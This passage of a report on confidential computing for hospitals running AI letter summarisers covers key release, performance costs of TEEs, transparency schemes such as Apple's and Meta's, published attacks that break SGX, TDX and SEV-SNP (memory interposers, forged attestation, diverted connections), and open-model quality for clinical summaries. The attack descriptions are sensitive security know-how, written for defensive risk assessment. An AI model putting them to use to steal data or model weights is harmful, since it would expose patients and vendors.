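5. The broker encrypts the model's key with a temporary key, encrypts the temporary key with the application's public key, and sends both.
6. The application uses its private key to recover the temporary key, then the model's key, and decrypts the model.

The application then runs the model on a sample patient. She is 37 and has had one pregnancy, and her blood glucose reading is 128 and her body mass index 36.5. The model also uses her blood pressure, skin thickness, insulin level and a score for family history. It classifies her as high-risk, and the application then clears the decrypted model from memory.

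Encrypting the model doesn't necessarily protect the data it processes, although Bartock and colleagues argue that it does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the two protections as independent, and describe a set-up in which the cloud company decrypts a customer's request before passing it to the protected machine. The cloud company could then read the patient's details but not the model.

A hospital that uses an unchanged open-weight summariser needs to protect its letters rather than the model, which is public. It can use the same six steps to release the private key that decrypts incoming letters.

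The application can still leak the letters by writing them to a log on an ordinary disk or in the cloud company's monitoring system. To test for this, staff can send a letter about an invented patient with an unusual surname, send a faulty request that makes the application report an error, and then search every log, error report and backup for the surname. Meta (2025) uses a filter that lets only approved kinds of log line leave the protected machine. Staff should also search their own computers, because Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists a low-severity finding that the app on the user's side could log sensitive data.

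### A vendor's encrypted model on the hospital's machines

In the cases so far, the hospital has kept secrets from the owner of a rented machine. When a vendor installs its model in the hospital's own building, as Google does with Gemini, the vendor needs to keep the model secret from the hospital. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, or standard design, for this arrangement. The vendor delivers its model encrypted, and a key-release service sends the key only to a confidential virtual machine that passes attestation. The letters stay in an environment the hospital controls, and the vendor doesn't see them.

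NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party controls and what it may not have:

| Party | What it controls | What it may not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Weights, contents of the virtual machine, conditions for releasing the key | Access to the hospital's systems, stored data or operating logs |
| Hospital, as data owner | Who may use the model, what data go in, what the logs keep | Unencrypted weights, model keys, the model's internals |
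| Operator of the machine | Hardware, network, storage, starting the virtual machine | Unencrypted weights, model keys, the contents of protected memory |
| Application developer | How the application handles prompts and users' permissions | Unencrypted weights, the vendor's keys |
| Key-release authority | Expected measurements, the rules for releasing keys | By default, administrator access to the machine |

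The hospital would probably be both the data owner and the operator, so its administrators would run a server whose memory they can't read. They could still switch it off, and NVIDIA acknowledges that the design can't prevent this.

NVIDIA also lists attacks the design doesn't stop. Some threaten the hospital: the vendor could supply a malicious virtual machine, its code could have a security flaw, or the application could log the letters. Physical attacks mainly threaten the vendor, because the hospital keeps the server in its own building and has unlimited time with it. Side channels and a corrupt administrator at the key-release service could harm either party.

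The hospital should worry most about the malicious virtual machine, because its staff may not be allowed to read the vendor's code. NVIDIA says the two sides can usually agree on signed builds, permitted network connections and logging rules without sharing all their source code. It adds that high-security projects may still need a source review or an outside audit, especially for code that handles customers' data, as a letter summariser does.

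The hospital also controls the network. The virtual machine has to contact the attestation and key services, and the hospital can't read those encrypted messages, but it can limit their total size. A typical letter takes up about 9 kilobytes, so a month's 200,000 letters take up 1.8 gigabytes. If the hospital limited outgoing data to 10 megabytes a month, malicious code could smuggle out only about 1,100 letters, or a few thousand if it compressed them.

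NVIDIA presents the design as protecting both the model and the data, whereas using a vendor's API protects only the model and using an open-weight model protects only the data. NVIDIA sells the GPUs that the design requires, and the documented version also depends on software from Canonical and Fortanix. If an open-weight model writes good enough summaries, the hospital doesn't need this design, because it has no vendor's secret model to protect.

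### How much protection slows a model down

In most measurements, the slowdown was below about 10%, but in one study, an unprotected GPU completed 45–70% more work than a protected one. These results are compatible because the studies measured different jobs.

| Study | Hardware | Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, 2024 | Intel Xeon Gold 6530 server | Llama 2, 7 and 13 billion weights; 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | SGX 4.58–6.55%, TDX 5.83–11.14% |
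| Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | One processor of the same kind of server | Llama 2; 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | SGX 4.80–6.15%, TDX 5.51–10.68% |
| The same study | Both processors | Llama 2 | TDX 12.11–23.81%, SGX up to 230% |
| The same study | One NVIDIA H100 NVL GPU | Llama 2, 7 billion weights; various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* | One NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 GB | Three models of 7 to 8 billion weights taking turns | Unprotected throughput 45–70% higher |

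The 2024 tests are mainly of historical interest. Earlier studies had found that TEEs slowed some programs by hundreds of percent, so many researchers had put only part of a model inside one. Chrapek and colleagues ran all of Llama 2 under SGX and TDX and lost little speed. Four of the six researchers worked for Intel. Everyone who wrote the 2025 study worked at ETH Zurich, though Intel lent them the hardware and commented on the work. The ETH Zurich team published its code and settings so that others can repeat the tests.

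During steady generation on an Intel processor, most of the slowdown comes from memory protection and from running a virtual machine. The processor has to decrypt the weights as it reads them, and virtual machines add an extra step to finding each item in memory. A virtual machine without protection was 1.82–5.38% slower than the bare hardware. A hospital that rents machines has that slowdown with or without TDX, so the fairer figure for TDX is the 3.02–7.01% slowdown it added to an ordinary virtual machine.

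Processing many letters together reduces the relative slowdown. The processor can read a block of weights once and use it for every letter in the batch, so it does more arithmetic for each byte it decrypts. In one test, the TDX slowdown fell to 2% in batches of 64 inputs. The H100 doesn't encrypt its main memory, so its slowdown comes mostly from encrypted transfers and starting each task. These take up a smaller share of the time as batches and inputs grow. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on NVIDIA's H200 with a newer Llama model.

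The slowdown grows when a model is too large for the memory attached to one processor and the server has to use both. The server then has to encrypt traffic between the processors, and the software available in 2025 often placed data in the wrong processor's memory. SGX had the largest slowdowns, up to 230%. One setting that divides a processor's memory into smaller regions raised the overhead of protection from about 5% to 42%, so an administrator who gets a poor result should check the settings before attributing it to encryption.

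**Loading models.** Martínez Ibarra and colleagues sent one GPU requests for three different models but let it hold only one at a time, so it had to keep swapping them. Loading took much longer in protected mode because the machine had to encrypt the weights on their way to the GPU. Generation speed didn't vary much, and in both modes the GPU spent less than half its time generating.

Suppose a batch takes 20 seconds to generate without protection and 21 seconds with it, a slowdown of 5%. Loading a model takes 10 seconds without protection and 25 seconds with it. If the GPU changes models before every batch, each round takes 30 seconds unprotected and 46 seconds protected, so the unprotected machine completes 53% more batches in the same time. If the GPU loads one model and processes 1,000 batches, the difference falls to about 5%.

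If an unprotected machine completes 45–70% more requests than a protected one, the protected one completes 31–41% fewer, not 45–70% fewer. With a 40-second limit, the protected machine answered half its requests in time, compared with 70% for the unprotected one. With an 80-second limit, both answered more than 90%.

A hospital that runs one summariser all month is less affected by slow loading. If protection added ten minutes to loading the model, and the machine restarted once a month, the hospital would lose about 0.02% of the month.

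*OpenPcc*, the paper on confidential AI services, reports measurements from a complete system with TDX, an H100 and Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Protection slowed generation by a median of 3.78% and lengthened the wait for the first token by a median of 6.73%. The wait grew most, by 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt, because fixed overhead takes up a larger share of a short job. A full attestation took about two seconds, but the user's software can reuse the result for several minutes.

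When given 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens at once, the protected system read about 24,000 tokens a second and wrote about 1,600. At those rates, the hospital's monthly 400 million tokens of letters and 60 million tokens of summaries would take about 15 hours. The job would take longer in practice because real letters are about twice as long as those prompts. But a month has about 720 hours, so a slowdown of 5 or 10% would make no practical difference to this hospital.

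These results don't apply to a 140-gigabyte model, which needs more than one H100. The direct links between H100s aren't encrypted, so a protected system has to send the traffic through the main processor. Chrapek and colleagues didn't measure how much this slows the model. NVIDIA's later B100 encrypts both its memory and its direct links to other GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues expected this encryption to add a noticeable slowdown, so a hospital with newer GPUs should run its own test, with and without protection, on real letters at the batch size it plans to use.

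### What users can check for themselves

Hospital staff who build their own application know what its measurements should be, but users of another company's service don't, so a valid attestation is of little use to them. Some companies therefore publish the measurements, and in some cases the software, so that outsiders can look for hidden functions.

| System | What the user's device can check | What outsiders can inspect |
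|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Whether Apple approved the server's software | All the compiled programs, and live servers in a research mode |
| Meta Private Processing | Whether the server's software is in a log kept by a third party | The compiled system and some of the source code |
| *OpenPcc* | Attestation of the processor and GPU together, and the server's key | The prototype's source code |
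| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Attestation, if the builder includes it | The paper only |

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple built it in 2024 entirely on its own chips. *OpenPcc* criticises that version because Apple both ran the service and vouched for the hardware. The paper adds that outsiders can examine the published programs but can't rebuild them, since Apple releases only part of the source code and build process.

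Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version of the service that runs in Google's data centres. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) of Google also announced this version in June. It uses NVIDIA GPUs, a Google security chip and Intel processors with TDX. At least two independent manufacturers have to vouch for the software on any component that could leak users' data. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware, so that nobody can quietly add a tampered server. These measures answer part of the criticism, although Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. Apple said in June that it would phase in all the protections over the summer.

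Meta designed Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages without letting its staff read them, and its newer Incognito Chat runs on the same system, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*. Before sending a message, the phone checks the server's attestation against a log kept by a third party. To run a program that spied on users, Meta would have to list it in the log, where researchers could find it. The phone also connects through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address so that Meta can't steer one person's messages to a tampered machine. Meta promised users an in-app record of their requests and the data they shared.

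Meta also paid for two audits. NCC Group (2025) examined, among other things, whether the published proofs covered both the server software and the instructions given to the language model. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 weaknesses across the two reports, and Trail of Bits rated eight of the 28 it found as high severity. One of the eight was that the attestation included no proof of being recent. Meta fixed the problems that Trail of Bits found before launch, according to CyberInsider (2026). The audits are a good reason to trust the service more, but they are also a warning to a hospital with two programmers, since a company with Meta's resources made eight serious mistakes on its first attempt.

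***OpenPcc*** is the design closest to what a hospital could run itself, because it uses hardware that anyone can rent. Before sending a prompt, the user's software checks that the verifier signed the result, that the processor and GPU meet the policy, and that the encryption key belongs to the attested server.

The prototype is less complete than *OpenPcc* suggests. The paper's comparison table gives the system full marks for builds that outsiders can reproduce and for hiding users' identities, but its list of future work includes a reproducible build, a public log of approved software and the relay that would hide users' addresses. The prototype also accepts processors whose security updates are out of date. A hospital could learn from the code but shouldn't use it to process patients' letters yet.

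The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is a guide to designing a protected AI system, and it contains nothing that Claude customers can check. A hospital can use it to learn what a vendor would have to show. If only the vendor builds the protected program, publishing the source code isn't enough, because the program may not match it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a build process that produces exactly the same file each time, so that the hospital, or an auditor it trusts, can repeat the build and compare the files.

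## How hardware isolation has been broken

Researchers have broken SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, and have found a way around the check that a GPU is running in protected mode. Some attacks require only control of the server's software, which a cloud company already has. Others require a few minutes of physical access to the inside of the server. Chipmakers usually fix the software flaws but decline to fix the physical ones, so the access an attack requires matters more to a hospital than the number of attacks.

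### Early attacks on SGX

Processors save time by working ahead. While a processor is still checking whether a program is allowed to read some memory, it may already be calculating with the contents. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data.

In August 2018, two research teams announced Foreshadow, an attack that recovered an enclave's data from such traces. Memory encryption didn't help, because data in the cache are unencrypted. The teams also extracted the key that Intel's quoting enclave used to sign attestations, so they could have made an ordinary program pass for an enclave. Intel responded with new microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor.

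Five years later, Downfall exploited another shortcut. When an Intel processor gathered values scattered around memory, it could leak data that another program had left in an internal buffer. A timeline of TEE failures on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists Downfall as an attack on SGX. Intel again issued new microcode, which slowed some programs considerably.

### Attacks by the machine's operator

AMD's SEV-SNP is meant to protect whole virtual machines even if the cloud company's hypervisor is malicious. In November 2026, researchers published two attacks that such a hypervisor could carry out, Mior and SKYFALL (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026).

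Mior, by a team at ETH Zurich, attacks the table that records who owns each page of memory. A small security processor on the AMD chip fills in this table when the server starts. The team redirected some of the processor's writes to a graphics card it controlled, so they never reached main memory. The team believes the processor reads the entries back to check them, and the card could return the expected values. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table was never filled in, including the entry that stops the hypervisor from editing the table.

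The hypervisor could then change the ownership rules. In all 1,000 attempts, the team switched on debugging for a virtual machine that had it disabled, then read and changed the machine's memory. They also copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation described the harmless software. A hospital that checked this attestation would have released its key to the attacker.

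*Mior* (2026) classes the attack as software-only because it doesn't require opening the server, but the attacker must control the hypervisor, the BIOS (the built-in software that starts the server) and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. A cloud company controls all three on every AI server it owns, though few outside hackers would. The researchers say their attack is within the scope of AMD's threat model, its published list of the attackers SEV-SNP should resist, because that model treats the BIOS as untrusted. They tested one processor from AMD's Zen 5 generation and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

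The SKYFALL attack, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, only reads data. An AMD processor finds data in its cache quickly by predicting the location from a short code calculated from the memory address. Different addresses can share a code, so the processor can briefly retrieve someone else's data. According to the paper, this also works for some data that ordinary software can't address, including the saved state of a protected virtual machine. The hypervisor makes the virtual machine fail to start, which leaves part of that state in the cache.

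The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way, but they had first changed the virtual machine's operating system so that it paused while the key was in the processor's registers. A real attacker would have to stop the machine at the right moment, which the team says a known technique can do.

AMD began addressing both attacks before they were published. It lists security firmware for Mior and microcode for SKYFALL, both dated 12 August. It planned to give server makers the remaining firmware for SKYFALL in November and for Mior in December. A hospital that rents its machine has to wait for the cloud company to install these updates.

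The hospital can refuse to use a machine until then. For an earlier flaw, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the lowest version number that a repaired processor should report in its attestation. The hospital can add that number to its key broker's policy so that the broker withholds the key from any machine that reports a lower one. A broker using the sample policy in NIST's draft would release the key to such a machine, because that policy doesn't enforce up-to-date firmware.

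That earlier flaw, Fabricked, gives a malicious host full access to protected memory with a 100% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD had fixes ready by December 2025, about four months before ETH Zurich disclosed the flaw. Those fixes don't stop Mior, which is a separate flaw.

SEV-SNP has had at least four software attacks besides Mior and SKYFALL since October 2025: RMPocalypse, StackWarp, Fabricked and Staleus. RMPocalypse and Fabricked corrupted the same ownership table as Mior. *Staleus* (2026) gave the hypervisor read and write access by making the security processor work from out-of-date memory. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that StackWarp could recover a private key from a single faulty signature. After six attacks in about 13 months, a hospital should assume that more exist and that a determined operator might know of one before AMD does.

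Intel and Microsoft jointly reviewed Intel's TDX, examining 29 possible ways to attack it, and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them broke TDX's basic guarantee that a virtual machine's data stays secret and unaltered.

Operators can also learn some information without breaking the isolation. TDXRay, a set of measuring tools, lets the host of a TDX machine trace which parts of memory the machine uses. A language model looks up a row of numbers for each token. In a model with a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, each row fills two whole pages of memory. If the model ran on the processor alone, a host that could see which pages it read might in principle work out some of the words. AMD, in *TDXRay*, classes all the techniques as known behaviours outside the scope of SEV-SNP. A hospital would therefore have to prevent this leak in its own software, as Privado did for image classifiers.

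### Reading encrypted memory from outside the processor

The physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and carries all the data between that module and the processor. The data is encrypted, but on large servers the same value written to the same address produces the same ciphertext each time, and the processor does not detect when old data is substituted for current data.

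| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does | Protection affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Records traffic | SGX |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects reads and writes | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP; NVIDIA's GPU attestation |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Makes writes disappear | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

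WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the repetition. Suppose a program loads each patient's HIV status, "positive" or "negative", into the same place in memory. An observer sees only two ciphertexts there. If the observer knows one patient's status, they can work out everyone else's without the encryption key. Both attacks also use this weakness to recover secret keys, which is harder but far more damaging.

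Battering RAM interferes with memory instead of only recording it. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the start-up checks, and then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. SecurityWeek notes that some of the same researchers had already broken AMD's protection with a $10 attack called BadRAM.

TEE.fail was the most damaging of the three 2025 attacks because it reached both the DDR5 memory in current servers and Intel's attestation keys. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building it for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a soldering iron. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) calls it a three-minute attack, although the attacker must also control the server's operating system.

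SGX and TDX attestations both depend on an Intel-certified key in each machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from fully updated machines and could then sign false attestations for any computer, including one with no protection. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the hospital's server. They can buy their own server, extract its key, and use it to sign attestations for a fake machine anywhere, though they would still have to get the hospital to connect to that machine.

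Intel decided not to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Intel (2025) says that when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption gives limited secrecy and no protection against altered or replayed data. It says it first stated this in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on that later attack. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change how the processor encrypts memory, so machines already in use will stay vulnerable. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) rules out a fix for Battering RAM because physical attacks are outside AMD's threat model.

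### How DDRop makes writes disappear

DDRop is the newest of these attacks and, according to its inventors, the first to alter the contents of memory on an up-to-date TDX machine. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the parts at $159 per device for a batch of ten, excluding labour. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and BIOS and one short visit to fit the device, after which the attack runs entirely in software.

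Suppose a protected virtual machine stores whether a patient agrees to share their records. The patient changes their answer from "yes" to "no", and the machine writes "no" to the same address. If the write never arrives, the encrypted "yes" stays there. It still decrypts without error the next time the machine reads it, because the processor encrypted it with the correct key for that address.

A DDR5 memory module checks each command for transmission errors, discards any faulty one and alerts the processor. DDRop's board introduces an error into a write command and blocks the alert, so the module discards the command and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The board runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

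*SecDDR* (2022) had already described a similar attack, in which an attacker tampers with the signals to a memory module so that old data stay in place. DDRop shows that an attacker can do this cheaply on a current cloud server.

Dropping one patient's update would do limited harm. De Meulemeester and colleagues showed a much more powerful attack, which drops writes to a page table, the table that maps a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. The TDX module, Intel's trusted software, fills each new page table with empty entries. When DDRop drops those writes, the table keeps old data that the attacker prepared in advance, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then access any part of the server's memory.

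The attacker's next options depend on the TDX machine's integrity mode. In the default mode, logical integrity, the processor restricts which software may use which memory but adds no cryptographic check to the data. In the optional mode, cryptographic integrity, the processor adds a check that fails if someone changes data encrypted with another virtual machine's key.

Under logical integrity, the attacker can read the memory of another customer's virtual machine. TDX stores a setting that controls whether a debugger may read the machine. The attacker doesn't have the victim's key, so anything they write over this setting decrypts to random data, which has a 50% chance of switching debugging on. If attempts are independent, five are enough 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The hypervisor then copies the victim's memory in plain text and restores the original setting. The victim keeps running,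 and its attestation looks the same as before.

Cryptographic integrity prevents that attack, but an attacker can still forge attestation in both modes. The attacker starts a malicious virtual machine. Because its records use the attacker's own key, the attacker can replace its measurement with that of a trusted program. The TDX module then issues a valid report with the false measurement.

Cryptographic integrity would protect letters already inside the hospital's virtual machine from DDRop's debugging attack, but the hospital could still send the next batch to an impostor whose attestation looked valid. It is still worth staff asking for cryptographic integrity when they rent a machine, though it doesn't make the attestation reliable against someone who can open the server.

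DDRop can interfere with virtual machines under AMD's SEV-SNP, but the team demonstrated forged attestation only on Intel's TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) also lists server-class SGX as affected. The team told Intel and AMD before publishing. Both companies had already placed the earlier interposer attacks out of scope.

### Attested connections that lead to another machine

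Genuine attestation doesn't protect the letters if they go to a different machine from the one the hospital checked. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the usual encryption for web connections. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker can divert a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised one, so that the client verifies the genuine server but encrypts its data for the compromised one.

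The weakness is that attestation identifies software, but not the machine running it or where that machine is. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The attack affects Meta's Private Processing and Contrast, a product from the German company Edgeless Systems. One of the resulting entries in the public register of flaws is rated high severity. The group that writes internet standards for attested connections is now adding formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design has its intended properties.

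A list of approved machines may not help the hospital here, because the attestation it checks can come from an approved machine. Encrypting each letter separately with a public key from the attestation would be safer, as NIST's example does with the model's key. Someone who diverts the connection then can't read the letters unless they have extracted the matching private key from the machine, for example with an interposer.

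### Attacks that reach protected GPUs

None of these attacks reads a protected GPU's own memory. TEE.fail gets around the GPU's protection by making the hospital believe it is using a protected GPU when it isn't.

The hospital checks one attestation for the virtual machine and another for the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the virtual machine's attestation and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They tried this with two applications, including a chat page for a language model, and both passed the checks while running with no TEE protection. A hospital relying on these checks would send its letters to a machine whose operator could read everything.

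NVIDIA's mode depends on the processor in another way, because each letter passes through the virtual machine on its way to the GPU and the summary returns by the same route. Mior, or DDRop under logical integrity, would therefore expose both to the operator even if the GPU worked perfectly.

Model weights can leak too. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted them by observing changes in encrypted memory. Weight theft matters more to a vendor than to a hospital running a public model.

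### Should physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD can fairly say they never promised that their hardware would resist an interposer. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, agrees that the threat models for hardware isolation have always excluded physical attacks. Data centres have guards, cameras and locked racks, and an attacker needs a separate interposer for each server they tamper with.

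De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that the technology is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider", which owns the building, employs the technicians and buys the servers. Chuang and colleagues also note that the makers rely on the operator for physical security, while many customers use TEEs because they don't want to rely on it. KU Leuven, where part of the DDRop team works, names healthcare among the services that depend on cloud computing and says the promise to shield data from the provider doesn't fully hold.

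The researchers have the better argument when a customer wants protection from the cloud company itself. Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust. A hospital renting a server must therefore trust the cloud company's guards and technicians, so the TEE reduces the hospital's dependence on the company but doesn't end it.

That reduction still has value. An administrator who might otherwise copy the letters remotely with ordinary tools needs, when there is a TEE, either an unpatched flaw or an accomplice who can open the right server and who leaves a piece of hardware behind. A bored or curious employee probably won't go to that trouble. The company itself could, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list government-compelled access as one way an interposer might get in. An order to tamper with a running server would be much more unusual than one for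 stored files, but a hospital that fears such an order can't rely on a TEE for protection against it.

Saying that TEE.fail requires "physical access" is also misleading, because attackers can open a server of their own, which a locked data centre does not prevent. Customers can respond by accepting attestations only from machines they know to be in a secure place. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adding such checks, and Intel says owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. These checks would stop an attacker who uses their own server, but not a cloud company that tampers with an approved one.

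AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and calls it out of scope, but still offers fixes, the first in December 2025. Firmware can't restore freshness to memory, however, because that would take a different chip.

### A vendor's model in the customer's building

The risk looks greater for a vendor that installs its encrypted model on a hospital's server, because the hospital can open the server whenever it likes. A dishonest customer could use a DDRop board to make a malicious virtual machine look like the vendor's, then request the key to the weights. TDX's stronger mode wouldn't prevent this, because forging the attestation works in both modes. Checking the machine's identity or location wouldn't help either, since the attack runs on the expected machine in its expected location. The customer would still need technical skill and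 control of the server's software, and would be breaking a contract. But the equipment costs $159, which is little compared with the value of a valuable model, and the vendor can't get the weights back once someone has copied them.

Vendors can make tampering harder to hide with sealed cases and inspections. They can also install only models they could afford to lose.

Chips that resist physical attack exist. In November 2026, TechPowerUp published AMD's announcement of tamper-resistant chips, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These chips belong to AMD's Versal line, which is used in specialised equipment, not to the EPYC line used in ordinary servers.

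The hospital's letters are safer in this arrangement than on a rented machine. Only the hospital's own staff can open the server, and they can probably already see the same letters in the patient system.

### Which attackers a TEE keeps out

The table assumes a current TDX or SEV-SNP machine with all available updates, and a hospital that checks the machine's attestation. "Slows" means the attacker needs an unpatched flaw or learns only part of the data.

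| Attacker | Effect of the TEE | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer of the same cloud | Stops | Breaking into the hypervisor no longer gives access to the hospital's memory |
| Cloud administrator using ordinary remote tools | Stops | The processor blocks the host from reading protected memory |
| Hacker or insider who controls the hypervisor and BIOS | Slows | They need an unpatched flaw like Mior |
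| Operator who tracks memory use | Slows | They see patterns instead of text, but patterns can reveal some of it |
| Technician who can open the server, working with someone who controls its software | Does not stop | DDRop can forge attestation, and in TDX's default mode it can expose memory |
| Anyone with an attestation key from another server | Does not stop, unless the hospital accepts only known machines | The key can vouch for a fake machine |
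| Government that can give the cloud company orders | Does not stop | The company can't simply copy the memory, but it can tamper with the server |
| Customer who wants to steal a vendor's model from a server in their own building | Does not stop | They can open the server, and DDRop can forge the attestation that releases the key to the weights |
| Chipmaker, or a thief with its signing keys | Does not stop | They can certify a false attestation |
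| Attacker who exploits a fault in the software inside the TEE | Does not stop | Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe |

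## Choosing an arrangement, with worked cases

No arrangement keeps everyone out, so an organisation has to decide what it most needs to protect, from whom, and at what price. It can do this in six steps, taken in order because an early answer often makes later work unnecessary.

1. Rank the assets, separately for each job. For the hospital group's summariser, patients' letters come first. For its invoice checker, the weights come first, because a supplier who knows them can get false invoices through.
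2. Name the attacker who matters most. Attwood (2025), in *Telecoms operators and other enterprises will increasingly opt for private cloud AI*, ranks a vendor's own service as the least private option, then public cloud, then private infrastructure. This ranking suits an organisation that mainly distrusts its providers. If it mainly fears criminals and has nobody to update a server, a private server may be the worst choice.
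3. Strike out whatever law or contract forbids. An American hospital needs a health-data agreement with any vendor that handles its letters. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a profile of OpenAI's model, notes that OpenAI offers one only for eligible endpoints used with zero data retention (ZDR) or modified abuse monitoring.
4. Test whether an open-weight model does the job. If it doesn't, the organisation needs a vendor's model, wherever that model runs.
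5. Compare the costs of the remaining arrangements, including staff time.
6. Choose the controls, such as masking for a vendor's service, prompt updates for an in-house server or strict key-release rules for a rented TEE. If nobody can operate a control, the organisation should drop the arrangement that depends on it.

Noles (2026), in *Local AI vs. Cloud AI for Enterprise Workloads*, also recommends deciding job by job, and many organisations already divide their work this way. Davison (2026), in *SA companies are shunning public cloud for AI workloads*, reports a survey of 1,500 technical staff in nine markets, commissioned by the data-software company Cloudera. In it, 66% said their organisations had moved at least some AI work out of the public cloud. This shows that such moves are common, but not that they made data safer.

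### How far behind are open-weight models?

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, scored the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 on its October index. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. On the previous version of the index, the gap was only 3 points.

Some of that widening may come from a change in the test, since the new version relies more on private questions, which developers can't train on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

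Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score matched one that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months between January and May.

The hospital's own gap would be larger, because the best open models don't fit on a modest server. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Kimi K2, an earlier model with a trillion weights, needed 16 NVIDIA A100 GPUs costing $240,000. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best closed models from a year or less before. If that still holds, a hospital with a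 cheap server would be using a model roughly as good as last year's best closed models.

### Does the gap matter for summarising letters?

The gap in scores probably matters little for summarising a clinic letter, which requires neither coding nor science. Coding and science make up half of Artificial Analysis's index, and the gap was widest on a very hard exam and on scientific research tasks.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* compared 16 models on American hospital notes, and no model scored best on every measure. When the models wrote summaries in their own words, the open models DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen-3-32B were among the best, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Models with 8 or 9 billion weights often did about as well as much larger ones.

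Doctors have also judged a small local model directly. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 heart surgeons rated summaries from a system built on an 8-billion-weight model. The average scores were at least 3 out of 5 for completeness, correctness and three other qualities, which is not high but is acceptable for a draft that a doctor will check. In a sample of ten, four of the doctors' own summaries had the wrong number of days since surgery, while none of the model's did.

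However, Rodrigues and Lopes (2025) found in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* that closed models, especially Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, beat Mistral and Llama 2, whose summaries often contained repetition or invented details. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, so the result is a poor guide to current open models.

A model can make mistakes wherever it runs. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that several open models running offline found facts in patients' records accurately but made some clinically significant errors. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, reviewers at a Dutch hospital who didn't know who had written each summary rejected 9 of 292 AI versions, or 3.1%. At that rate, the hospital group would produce about 6,200 unacceptable summaries a month.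 Its rate may be lower, since one letter is easier to summarise than a whole hospital stay, but doctors would still have to check the summaries.

None of these studies used the hospital's own letters, so the hospital should run its own test. It could give the same 300 letters to an open model and a cheap vendor model, then ask doctors to mark any error that could change a patient's treatment, without telling them which model wrote what. Before sending anything to the vendor, the hospital needs either a signed contract or letters about invented patients.

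If a model makes no serious errors on 300 letters, this shows with 95% confidence only that its true rate of serious errors is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would still produce a clean result about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). That could still mean up to 2,000 letters with serious errors a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 letters with no serious errors.

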